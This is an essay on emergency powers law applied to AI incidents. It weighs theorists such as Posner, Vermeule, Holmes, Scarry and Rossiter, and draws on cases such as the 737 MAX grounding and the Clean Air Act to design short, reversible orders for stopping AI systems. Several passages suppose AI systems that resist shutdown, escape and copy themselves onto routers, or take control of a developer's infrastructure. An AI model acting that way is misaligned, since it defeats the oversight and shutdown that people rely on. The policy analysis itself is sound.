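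Posner and Vermeule conclude that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in emergencies. They argue that judges should neither second-guess security policy nor block it on constitutional grounds. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they even doubt that judges should be more skeptical of a president who acts alone than of one who acts under a statute.

Their earlier article, *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), responds to two common objections. The first is that emergency powers work like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and never shrinking back. Posner and Vermeule find no convincing mechanism that would cause this. France counts against their view, since it made versions of several emergency powers permanent in 2017, but one country cannot establish a general rule. The second objection is that frightened officials choose badly. Posner and Vermeule reply that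 fear also makes people attend to real dangers.

The frontier is hard to dispute. Vermeule points out that critics who find a policy that wastes both security and liberty have not refuted the thesis, because it allows for such policies. But the thesis then depends mostly on its claim that there is little slack, meaning little room to improve security or liberty without reducing the other. For AI emergencies, that claim looks false. Choosing a lead agency would improve the response with almost no loss of liberty, and putting an expiry date on an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would protect liberty while barely reducing security.

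The thesis also assumes that the executive judges the balance honestly, which an official acting on a pretext does not do. Posner and Vermeule's best answer came in a later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), where they argued that elections and public opinion restrain presidents better than legal checks do. That is somewhat reassuring when voters can see what the president did, but much less so when the evidence is classified or the emergency is timed to affect the election.

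### Rules that make responders faster

Holmes (2009) recalls in *In Case of Emergency* how two nurses rushed in to prepare a blood transfusion for Holmes's daughter, who was in a coma. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the chart. Then they swapped and did it again. They knew that delay could kill a patient, but they took the extra seconds because people under pressure misread labels, and the wrong blood can also kill.

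Holmes, a law professor at New York University, concludes from this that urgency is a reason to follow rules. Staff who already know the procedure don't have to work out what to do or who should do it. A team can rehearse a rule before an emergency and new members can learn it, but a team cannot rehearse a leader's discretion. The routine also leaves people more attention for whatever is unusual about the case. In one study that Holmes cites, a five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months. A federal office then banned the checklist, saying it violated patients' right to informed consent. Holmes concedes, citing the ban, that a badly designed rule can undo a good one.

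A defender of executive discretion can object that hospitals see the same emergencies repeatedly, while a new kind of threat has no established procedures. Holmes answers by separating urgency from novelty. For urgent and familiar dangers, responders need direct commands, such as "always wash your hands". For new dangers that develop slowly, they need rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. Holmes thinks supporters of discretion confuse the two, and so justify secret decisions about a threat that will last for decades as if it were as urgent as a house fire. The benefits of secrecy and speed may outweigh the drawbacks when a government carries out a policy, but probably not when it is choosing one.

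Drilling a response in advance works well for a theft of model weights, because thieves have copied valuable files for decades and the immediate response is nearly always to cut the connection. An AI system that resists shutdown in a way nobody foresaw would be both urgent and new. That is the hardest case for Holmes's argument, and he accepts that some emergencies need a mixture of rules and discretion. Even then, responders can drill the steps that do not change, such as checking who is calling and preserving the logs.

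Holmes and Vermeule also disagree about the lessons of the years after September 11. Vermeule wrote on the 15th anniversary that American law had given up "some liberty for greater gains in security". Holmes traces some of the worst policy mistakes between 2001 and 2008 to a presidency that nobody could effectively check. On that view, the missing safeguards made the country less safe as well as less free. Neither can show how those years would have gone under different rules.

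### Deliberating before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, a social theorist at Harvard, criticized what she called the argument from speed in *Citizenship in Emergency*, an essay published a year after the September 11 attacks. For fifty years, she wrote, American leaders had set aside the constitutional requirement that Congress declare war, on the grounds that modern weapons left no time for it. The attacks tested whether centralized command was fast. By her count, the military had 55 minutes between Flight 77's loss of radio contact and its crash into the Pentagon, but the fighter jets arrived too late. For the last 20 of those minutes, the Justice Department knew from a passenger's call that hijackers controlled the plane.

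The passengers on Flight 93 attacked the hijackers about 23 minutes after their first recorded calls. In that time they worked out where the hijackers were, learned by telephone about the attacks on the World Trade Center, checked the story with several people on the ground, discussed a plan and voted on it. The plane crashed in Pennsylvania without reaching its target.

The 9/11 Commission's findings, published after Scarry wrote her essay, change the comparison. The Commission put the Pentagon crash at 9:37, eight minutes earlier than she did, and found that the military's air defense center learned only at 9:34 that Flight 77 was missing. Lack of information held the military back more than its chain of command did. Charles Knight, replying to the essay, added that the jets could fly more than twice as fast as she reported. Paul Kahn doubted that Flight 93 offered much of a general lesson,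 since nobody had a chance to deliberate before the Oklahoma City bombing or the anthrax letters.

Kahn is right that the victims of most attacks do not have 23 minutes and a telephone. Scarry's case is more useful on deliberation before an emergency. In an interview with David Johnson about her later book, *Thinking in an Emergency*, she said that people can argue over a procedure at leisure, write down what they decide, and then act on it very quickly. A surgeon may have to invent one step during an operation, but has already rehearsed the other nine. Her examples include mutual aid agreements on the Canadian plains and the neighborhood associations whose members helped dig out survivors of the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The associations had never practiced for an earthquake, but their members were in the habit of working together from sweeping streets and looking after elderly neighbors, and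 this helped them in the rescue.

People who deliberate in advance may prepare for the wrong emergency, as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act apparently did when they excluded structured testing. Scarry's approach can still work in that case if the procedure also settles who decides when the situation does not match the plan. AI companies could make their own mutual aid agreements, for instance on model access for defenders like Hugging Face's.

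### Whether law can govern an emergency

Holmes and Scarry both assume that officials will follow rules written beforehand. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, denied that such rules could bind anyone in an extreme emergency. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Schmitt argued that every legal rule presupposes a normal situation. In his view, no legislature can list in advance every danger to the state or every measure that might be necessary, so someone has to decide both that an emergency exists and what to do about it, and the law can at most name that person.

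A constitution can still fix how long an emergency lasts and who may end it without predicting what the emergency will be. South Korea's drafters did not foresee President Yoon's reasons for declaring martial law, but the rule that let the National Assembly end it still worked. Schmitt could reply that soldiers, not the constitution, determined whether the Assembly could vote. That is partly true, but many soldiers held back, probably in part because they doubted that their orders were legal. Schmitt did not always take the extreme position himself. Schmitt (1926) wrote that as long as a constitution is in effect, only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable, however extensive the dictator's powers.

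The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter wanted to make temporary dictatorship safe for democracies. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he held that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. His model was the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months. But he also warned, in a passage reproduced in *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018), that citizens must always fear a declaration of martial law and sometimes bitterly resist it. He therefore set eleven conditions. Among them, the people who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or ends, the government must provide for its termination at the outset, and no measure may be permanent.

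Germany's Weimar Republic is the obvious case against Rossiter. Article 48 of its constitution let the president temporarily suspend basic rights to restore order, but required him to revoke the measures if parliament demanded it. When parliament voted in July 1930 to revoke an emergency decree, President Hindenburg dissolved it and soon issued a new version of the decree. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, another Article 48 decree suspended civil liberties, which stayed suspended while the Nazis ruled. Rossiter, who studied Weimar closely, could answer that it broke the most important of the eleven conditions, because the president decided when an emergency existed and could dismiss the parliament that was supposed to end it. That answer defends the conditions but also shows how much Rossiter's argument depends on them. A law that adopts Rossiter's dictatorship without separating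 the power to declare an emergency from the use of emergency powers would have the same flaw as Weimar's constitution.

Oren Gross, a law professor, feared that legalizing emergency measures would make them permanent. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross proposed that officials should break the law openly if they believe a catastrophe requires it, then admit what they did and let the public judge. Prosecutors might bring charges, but a jury might acquit or legislators might ratify the act. In the spring of 1861, with Congress out of session, President Lincoln enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Lincoln then asked Congress to approve, and it ratified the military measures that August but did not authorize the suspension until 1863.

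Gross's proposal depends on officials being candid, which an official acting on a pretext would not be, and a frightened public might approve nearly anything. Gross counts on uncertainty to deter abuse, since an official who cannot know whether the public will forgive an illegal act has a strong reason to make sure the danger is real. This deterrent is weakest against a president who controls the prosecutors or expects to stay in power. An illegal act that nobody ratifies also sets no precedent.

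### A report of stolen weights at 2 a.m.

Suppose a duty officer in a government security agency takes a call at 2 a.m. An engineer at a cloud company reports heavy traffic going from the machines that store a developer's model weights to an unfamiliar address abroad. The engineer thinks it is a theft, but it could be a backup that someone forgot to announce. The developer's security chief is not answering. Cutting the connection would also cut off several hundred other customers. The company wants an order before it does that, and a statute lets the officer give one.

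Posner and Vermeule would have the officer weigh the harms and act. If theft is as likely as not and a completed theft would be nine times as bad as a needless disconnection, the order to disconnect is easy to justify. In their view, a judge who reviewed the order later should defer to the officer's judgment.

Holmes would want the officer to have a checklist. Following it, the officer calls the engineer back on a number already on file, and a colleague reads out the name of the connection while the engineer reads it from the screen, as the nurses did with the blood. If nobody can confirm within a few minutes that the transfer is authorized, the officer cuts the connection. Attacking the foreign server is a less familiar and less urgent decision, so the officer should wake people who can offer a second opinion.

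In Scarry's view, the problem began earlier, when the engineer had to phone for permission at all. The cloud company, its customers and the government could have agreed months before that whoever is watching the traffic may cut it off. The officer could then have spent the first minutes warning other companies that the same thieves might target them next.

Under Rossiter's conditions, the person who gives the orders cannot also decide that emergency powers apply, so the officer needs a designated official elsewhere to agree that this is an emergency. The officer may then order only that the connection be cut. The order must have an end date, and the officer must answer for it afterward.

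Schmitt would care little about the checklist or the second official if the danger to the state were grave enough. But on his view a duty officer is not the sovereign, so the officer would have to wake whoever really decides, probably the president, and obey even if the statute forbids what the president wants. Briefing a president in the middle of the night could easily take longer than following Rossiter's rule.

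Gross's proposal adds something distinctive only if no statute authorizes the disconnection. The officer would then order it anyway, admit the next morning that no law allowed it, and ask Congress for approval. This plan might fail because the cloud company's lawyers want an order that protects the company from its other customers' claims, and an order that its own issuer calls illegal would not do that. Openly breaking the law is more useful for steps that officials can carry out themselves.

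None of these writers except Schmitt would make the officer wait for permission from someone who may take hours to reach. They disagree much more about who should prepare the response and who should judge it afterward.

### What each safeguard costs in time

The table assumes that the model is one terabyte, and that it takes ten minutes to find a second signer, three hours to find a judge and three days to hold a vote.

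| Safeguard required before the order takes effect | Delay | Copied during the delay at 100 megabits per second | Copied during the delay at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of permitted measures, written record, expiry date | None | None | None |
| Second signature | 10 minutes | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| A judge's approval | 3 hours | 13.5% | All of it |
| A legislature's vote | 3 days | All of it | All of it |

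The safeguards in the top row can have other drawbacks. A closed list delays nobody if it contains the measure the officer needs, but if it doesn't, the officer has to find another law or go without. An expiry date causes no delay at 2 a.m., but it may end a necessary order weeks later because nobody renewed it. A second signature takes ten minutes only if someone has arranged for the second signer to be reachable. If the signer is asleep with the telephone off, the delay could be as long as the wait for a judge.

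A check that delays an order can be worthwhile if it prevents enough needless orders. As before, *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, *L* is the loss from failing to stop it, and *A* is the loss from a needless order. Let *r* be the share of needless orders that the check catches, and *h* the chance that the delay allows a real thief to finish. If the check never blocks a needed order, it does more good than harm when (1 − *p*) × *r* × *A* is greater than *p* × *h* × *L*. If *p* is 0.5 and *L* is nine times *A*, *r* must be more than nine times *h*.

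If the officer has no idea how far the thief has got, and data is leaving at 100 megabits per second, waiting ten minutes for a second signature has a 0.75 percent chance of making the order too late. The signature is worth the wait if it prevents at least about 7 percent of needless orders. Waiting for a judge's approval has a 13.5 percent chance of making the order too late. To be worth the wait, the approval would have to prevent more than 120 percent of needless orders, which is impossible. At 1 gigabit per second, even the second signature would have to prevent about 68 percent.

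People who fear abuse may consider a needless order as bad as a completed theft. By that standard, at the slower speed, a judge's approval is worth waiting for if it prevents at least 13.5 percent of needless orders. So speed and safeguards do conflict when a check must come first.

A legislature can avoid much of that conflict by having the check happen after the order takes effect. If the order takes effect at once and a judge reviews it at 5 a.m., the review gives the thief no extra time. If the judge cancels the order as needless, the cloud company's customers will have been offline for three hours.

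## Limiting fast action to reversible and listed measures

One proposal for keeping both speed and review would let officials act at once, but only with measures that can be undone later and that a statute lists in advance. They would need approval before taking any other measure. The limit to reversible measures matters because a judge may not review an order until after it has been carried out. If an official ordered a developer to delete its model at 2 a.m., rather than ordering a cloud company to cut a connection, a judge could rule the order unlawful at 5 a.m. but could not bring the model back.

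Requiring fast measures to be reversible limits the damage a mistaken or dishonest order can do. A *closed list*, meaning a complete list of the permitted measures, keeps officials from inventing new ones under pressure. The AI Kill Switch Act partly applies both limits. It names four stopping actions and requires companies to preserve model weights, but its wording may also allow actions it doesn't name.

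### What officials can undo

An official can lift any order, so "reversible" has to mean more than that. The order itself is a legal duty, and its direct effects are the changes it makes to the system and to who can use it. Some consequences last after those changes end. The direct effects of the June 2026 order against Anthropic ended when its models came back online, but the promises the company made in the meantime about future releases are a lasting consequence.

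A measure is reversible if, once the order ends, the company can soon return the system and its users to where they were, and nobody keeps an advantage that the order gave them. This definition is workable because it covers only direct effects. No measure would qualify if lasting consequences also counted, since even an hour offline can make a customer miss a deadline. Officials have to weigh those consequences when they decide whether to stop a system.

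That cost can be high. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The government could not bring the rigs back by lifting the halt.

| Measure | What returns when the order ends | What may not return |
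|---|---|---|
| Throttling (slowing a model or limiting requests) | Full speed | Time lost on urgent work |
| Cutting off one account | The account and its data | An opportunity the user missed |
| Suspending a model for everyone | Access, after engineers restart it | Customers who left; people harmed by the outage |
| Preserving weights and logs | The company's freedom to delete them | Users' privacy, if someone read or stole the logs |
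| Deleting weights | Nothing, unless someone kept a copy | The model, and evidence of what it did |
| Seizing servers | The equipment | Other customers' lost service; the secrecy of anything officials copied |
| Commandeering a model | The company's control of it | Information officials gathered, decisions they made and copies they kept |

The first four measures are reversible, although suspending a widely used model can do much more lasting harm than cutting off one account. Seizing servers is a borderline case, because officials can return nearly everything if they seal the machines and leave the disks unread, but they keep what they learn if they search the disks.

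Deleting weights is a poor emergency measure even when the danger is real. A company that complies can't get its model back, and a dishonest company can keep a hidden copy. The order in the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete its facial-recognition images and the models built from them, and banned it from using such systems in its stores for five years. In an emergency, a ban on use gives much of the same protection and leaves the model intact in case the alarm was false. The weights could still be stolen, so an emergency order should also require the company to store them securely.

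A list can also rank measures by severity and require officials to choose the mildest one they reasonably expect to work. In December 2023, a recall overseen by the US auto safety regulator used a software update to add driver alerts and restrictions to the Autosteer feature in about two million Teslas, without taking the cars off the road. But the law should not make officials try each measure in turn, because a thief could finish copying a model while they found out that throttling was not enough.

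### A rule for deciding when to stop

Officials who compare the expected benefit of a stop with its expected losses should act if *p* × *H* is greater than *C* + *B*, where *p* is again the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm that the stop would avert, *C* is the loss from stopping, and *B* is the expected loss from abuse. Unlike the earlier formula for honest mistakes, this one counts the loss from stopping even when the alarm is real.

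All the numbers in this example are invented. An alarm has a 5 percent chance of being real, and the incident would do $10 billion in harm, so a stop that prevented all of it would be worth $500 million on average. A three-day stop costs $150 million, so it passes the test if the expected cost of abuse is below $350 million. Permanently withdrawing the model would cost $2 billion, so the alarm would need a more than 20 percent chance of being real to justify it, even if nobody could abuse the order.

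The three days also give investigators time to learn more. If they put the chance at 30 percent, the expected harm is $3 billion and a permanent withdrawal may be justified. If they put it at 0.5 percent, the expected harm is $50 million, and even another three days would cost too much. Officials who start with the permanent measure can't use what investigators learn afterward.

A short expiry lowers the expected damage from abuse because an order issued on a pretext has less time to do harm. Suppose an order has a 2 percent chance of being a pretext, and a pretextual order does $500 million of damage a day. Each day the order stays in force then adds $10 million in expected damage.

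| | 3-day order | 30-day order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected cost of abuse | $30 million | $300 million |
| Chance of a real emergency needed to justify the order | More than 1.8% | More than 18% |

Expiry may also lower the 2 percent, since a three-day order is little use to someone who wants a rival's tools switched off for a month. But the damage from abuse may not build up evenly, and if it all happens on one day, a three-day limit prevents none of it. If even a three-day order had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a government entrench itself, and people valued that loss at $500 billion, the abuse term would rise by $500 million and the stop would fail the test.

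Nobody can measure that chance, so the rule cannot settle the argument. But it shows that a temporary stop needs much weaker evidence than a permanent one, provided the stop prevents the harm. If an attacker can wait three days, *H* is much smaller than $10 billion.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law already lets an official stop a whole class of machines at once. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. On March 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model with immediate effect, although it did not yet know the cause. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that showed "some similarities" between the crashes.

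The FAA already had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX but did not use it quickly. China had grounded the plane two days earlier and the European regulator one day earlier. Before its own grounding order, the FAA had kept reaffirming that the plane was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

The order let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and operators could get permits for flights without passengers, for instance to reach a storage site or test a repair. An order against an AI system could similarly let a harmless task reach a safe stopping point, and let engineers run the model in isolation to study the fault.

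The 737 Max grounding lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists specific conditions for return: new flight-control and display software, revised crew procedures, wiring changes, a sensor test and a readiness flight. Pilots also needed new training.

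The FAA, rather than Boeing, judged whether the repair to the 737 MAX was adequate. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes software audits, public comments on the design changes, and a review by experts who had played no part in approving the original plane. The FAA's head took the new pilot training and then flew the plane for two hours. The grounding ended while Ethiopia's crash investigators were still at work, because the FAA required proof that Boeing had fixed the danger but not a finished account of the accident.

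Perez thinks AI governance still lacks this sequence of detection, halt, repair, testing and conditional return. Anthropic's models came back in a similar way, but no statute had set out the steps. A law could require every emergency order to name the suspected defect, the evidence that would show the company had fixed it, and who would judge that evidence.

The grounding is a worse model for how long an AI order should last. It had no expiry date and stayed in force until the FAA decided it was no longer needed. Boeing effectively had to prove the plane was safe, which was reasonable because engineers had established ways to test an aircraft. For many AI dangers, no test could prove a model is safe, so an order that lasts "until safe" might never end. An official who wanted to keep a company offline could also keep asking for more tests.

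### Sixty days under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act instead makes the government go to court to keep an emergency order in place for long. Under the emergency section of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may ask a court to stop pollution that poses an "imminent and substantial endangerment". If a lawsuit would be too slow, the EPA may issue its own order, which takes effect at once, but it must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order expires after 60 days unless the government sues. A suit extends it by 14 days, and only the court can extend it further.

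In 2021, the EPA used this power against the Limetree Bay oil refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. After four incidents, it ordered the refinery on May 14 to stop operating, audit its equipment and plan repairs. The Department of Justice sued on July 12, the day before the order would have lapsed. The same day, the company agreed that to restart, it would have to remove the danger, give the government and the court 90 days' notice and install air monitors at nine sites (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay*, 2021).

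The deadline required the government to bring its case to a judge within two months, a requirement the FAA did not face during the 20-month grounding. But the refinery was already heading toward an indefinite shutdown, so lifting the order, which was legally reversible, would not necessarily bring the business back. The order was probably not the only reason for the shutdown, because the U.S. Department of Justice says the company had announced a voluntary halt the day before.

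A 60-day suspension would be long for an AI service, since it could cover most of an election campaign. Under the Act as passed in 1970, the EPA could only go to court. In 1977, Congress allowed emergency orders of 24 hours, or 48 if the government sued, and in 1990 it extended them to 60 days. Twenty-four hours was perhaps too little time to prepare a lawsuit, but the extension also shows that legislators may later loosen a strict limit.

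Perez proposes that an order to interrupt AI activity state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and specify who may certify that the conditions for restarting have been met. This would combine the Clean Air Act's deadline with return conditions like those Boeing faced. During the emergency, the government would have to prove that the danger continues. A court that later ordered a longer suspension could require the company to prove that its repair worked.

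### Stops that no official orders

Traders know in advance which price falls will make US stock exchanges stop trading and for how long, so an official has no chance to invent a pretext for a halt. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the thresholds. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent threshold applies.

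The halts happened four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that prices stabilized afterward. Some economists had feared the opposite, a "magnet effect" in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so cause it. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed but concluded that the halts helped steady the market.

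These results are encouraging for automatic stops, but exchanges have a clear trigger, which AI operators mostly lack. Everyone can see the index, and nobody disputes whether it has fallen 7 percent. An operator can measure some signs of danger almost as clearly, such as the amount of data leaving the servers that hold a model's weights, but has no comparable measure of whether a model is deceiving its developer.

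Gruetzemacher distinguishes automatic circuit breakers for accidents from deliberate escalation against a resisting system, and this distinction also affects how long a stop should last. A circuit breaker can reset quickly because breaking the connections between the systems ends the accident. Officials should keep each measure against a resisting system in place until they have verified that it worked, because the system adapts to whatever responders do.

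Gruetzemacher's scale has three grades of measures. The mildest affect at most a single data center, the next include shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network, and the most severe are infrastructure shutdowns. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident justifies a grade of measures once its damage is about as great as the damage those measures would cause. For the same reason, he advises against most automatic stops at the top grade, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

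That threshold would often have officials act too late, because it compares the harm a measure would cause with damage that has already happened. When an escaped system is spreading, the harm expected over the next few hours matters more. Officials applying the rule with *p* and *H* could act before the system had done any damage.

A serious objection to automatic expiry is that a containment order could lapse because someone forgot to renew it, letting a hostile system out. A law can reduce this risk by ending the order gradually. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems return in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. The law could require this even after the order has lapsed, and require that users immediately regain access to unaffected copies.

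Officials must still work out which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not explain how to do this and that the lines between its grades are unclear. If officials mistake a resisting system for an accident, they may restart it too soon, while the opposite mistake may keep a harmless service offline for weeks.

### Hard cases

Suspending an AI model for 12 hours on election day can do permanent damage. Suppose officials shut down a model that one party uses to tell its supporters where to vote and to arrange rides. The order is on the list and expires that evening, and the company can restore everything it loses, but the supporters who stayed home cannot vote the next day. Forbidding all stops near an election would let an attacker take advantage of that period. A legislature could instead limit fast orders in the final weeks to the system that caused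 the incident and the accounts involved in it. A broader stop would need approval first, even if that caused some delay.

A suspension can also kill people who depend on the system. Suppose 300 hospitals use a model to check prescriptions, and at each hospital it catches one dangerous error a day that the staff would miss. If the hospitals had no substitute, a three-day suspension would let through 900 errors. Officials might exempt the hospitals from the suspension or move them to an earlier version of the model. Neither works if the fault is in the part the hospitals use and the earlier version has it too. Hospitals therefore need a substitute ready before the emergency, either another company's model or a manual procedure that staff have practiced.

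A stopped machine can be dangerous too. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. After a small fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut off the engine, following the railway's instructions. Without the engine running, the air brakes lost pressure, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada and the United States responded with new rules for securing parked trains. Perez points out that the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to stop "in a safe state" but does not define that state. An emergency plan for a model used in hospitals or power grids should specify what must keep running after the stop.

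A three-day order lasts a month if it is renewed nine times. Officials can also extend an order without calling it a renewal. In 2010, after a court blocked the Interior Department's drilling moratorium, the department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court later held that this did not violate the first ruling, which covered only the original order. An AI statute should therefore count any new order about the same incident as a renewal. It should also require new evidence for each renewal and set a maximum total duration that only a court or legislature could extend.

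A closed list also prevents officials from quickly using a measure its drafters didn't foresee. Suppose copies of an escaped agent are running on millions of home internet routers, and the only fast way to stop them is for the manufacturers to send an update that disables the devices. If the statute lists only orders to AI developers and cloud companies, officials would have to persuade the manufacturers or go to court while the copies spread.

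### Whether to allow measures outside the list

Supporters of a *residual power* would let officials take other necessary measures when nothing on the list works. They can point out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated through a shared store of software components, which few legislators would have thought to list. Officials facing a catastrophe will probably act anyway, so a legislature may do better to set conditions for unlisted measures than to leave officials to improvise. The Clean Air Act follows this approach, allowing "such orders as may be necessary" and relying on the deadline and the courts to prevent abuse.

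Opponents of a residual power reply that it can make the list pointless, because an official who dislikes the list's limits will claim that the situation is exceptional. Broad wording also doesn't guarantee fast action. The EPA has a similarly broad emergency power over drinking water, but was slow to use it in 2015 when the water in Flint, Michigan, was contaminated. The agency's inspector general found that the EPA had enough information to issue an order in June, and held back partly because officials wrongly believed they had no authority. A list that named the measure might have prevented that mistake.

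Much of the disagreement disappears if the legislature lists measures by what they do rather than by the technology they affect. "Disconnect a device or service from the network" would cover a data center, a software store and a home router. The list would still eventually omit a measure that officials need, so a narrow power to use unlisted measures seems worth having. It could allow only reversible stopping measures, expire after 24 hours and require officials to explain in writing why no listed measure would work. Twenty-four hours is long enough to disrupt an election, so the extra limits near a vote should apply to this power too.

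### Why directing power does not fit

Even a narrow residual power should not include directing power, because directing power gives officials a lasting advantage and so is not reversible. Suppose a government takes over a company's model for ten days to defend the power grid. After returning it, officials may still have a copy of the weights or a new model trained on its answers. The company would find it as hard to confirm that they had deleted everything as the government would if the roles were reversed. It would also have to check its own model for hidden changes before letting customers use it again. An expiry date offers weak protection, since ten days may be enough to copy the model and search millions of messages.

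Officials with only a power to stop activity can still require a company to take some positive steps. The EPA made Limetree Bay audit its refinery, but the agency did not use the refinery to produce oil for itself. An AI order could likewise require a developer to preserve logs, test a repair or warn its users. Officials may require the company to make its own system safe, but not to use that system on the government's behalf.

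The best argument for crossing that limit is that an AI system might be the only thing fast enough to find and disable another one. Gruetzemacher places such "countermeasure AI" in the mildest grade of response because it does little damage to infrastructure. But it is among the most dangerous measures when judged by what officials could keep or misuse afterward. Gruetzemacher also warns that an AI built to hunt a rogue system would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. A government that wants one can contract with a willing developer and test the system before an emergency, so it doesn't need the power to take over someone else's system.

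## Secret action with notice to a few legislators

Expiry dates and closed lists restrain officials only if somebody outside the executive knows that an order exists. But some emergency measures have to begin in secret, because publicity would defeat them. Under American law, the president may keep an operation abroad secret from the public but must tell a few members of Congress.

### What has to stay secret, and for how long

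A thief who learns that investigators have found the server holding stolen model weights can copy the files somewhere else. An attacker who hears of a planned shutdown can strike first. An escaped AI system might also prepare if it reads the news or its developer's internal messages. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents controlled parts of the company's research infrastructure before anyone stopped them, so responders to a similar incident would have to plan on a network the agents could not reach.

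Officials need secrecy in these cases until the measure takes effect. How long they need it afterward depends on what they are hiding.

| Information | Reason to hide it | When the reason usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| That officials used an emergency power | The thief or the system might react in time | When the measure has taken effect everywhere |
| The target | Accomplices or other copies may still be active | When responders have contained the incident |
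| The method | Others could block it or imitate it | When companies have repaired the flaw it relies on, perhaps years later |

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The next day, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) described a hidden effort by the National Security Agency that was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The agency may have excellent reasons to conceal which cryptography is weak, but those reasons would not automatically justify concealing that it was pressing companies to slow down.

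### How covert action law works

The main statute is the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. It defines a covert action as a government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role becoming apparent. Gathering intelligence doesn't count, nor do traditional military, diplomatic and law-enforcement activities. The procedure runs as follows:

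1. The president determines that the action is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy objective and important to national security, and signs a written *finding* to that effect. The finding must name every agency with a significant part and specify whether outsiders, such as companies, will take part too. It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute.
2. If there is no time to write a finding, someone must make a written record of the president's decision on the spot. The president then has at most 48 hours to turn it into a finding. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened.
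3. Before the action begins, the president reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only eight people: the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, and both parties' leaders in each chamber. The other committee members get only a general description. Within 180 days, the president must show them the finding or give the eight leaders a written reason for continuing to withhold it.
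5. A president who gives no advance notice must fully inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

The 48-hour limit applies only to writing the finding. The statute sets no fixed deadline for late notice to Congress, and presidents have taken advantage of this.

The statute also forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Without that ban, a president could use covert action, which is meant for foreign enemies, against domestic opponents.

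Military cyber operations have a firmer deadline. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. The requirement covers operations against a foreign country or terrorist organization that the United States is not openly fighting, if they carry at least a medium risk of consequences such as retaliation or collateral damage. It excludes covert actions, but the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that cyber tools used in a covert action fall under the rules on findings.

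If the military deleted stolen weights from a foreign ministry's server, it would probably have to notify Congress under this section. It might not have to if the server belonged to a criminal gang, or if the target were an escaped AI system on rented machines abroad, because neither is a country or a terrorist organization.

### How the rules arose and failed

In 1974 the Hughes-Ryan amendment first required presidents to justify each covert operation with a finding and to report it to Congress. Eight committees eventually received these reports. In April 1980, President Carter sent a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees, because he feared a leak. Most members reportedly understood his decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Senator Birch Bayh suggested that future presidents could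 tell fewer members, so that at least somebody in Congress would know. Later that year Congress gave presidents the option of telling only eight congressional leaders, and reduced the number of committees that regularly received reports to two.

Notice can also be false. Under President Reagan, the CIA mined and attacked harbors in Nicaragua in 1983 and 1984. *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019) recounts that CIA officers led the attacks, although the presidential finding had indicated that no Americans would take part. CIA director William Casey then signed an agreement with the Senate committee promising better notice.

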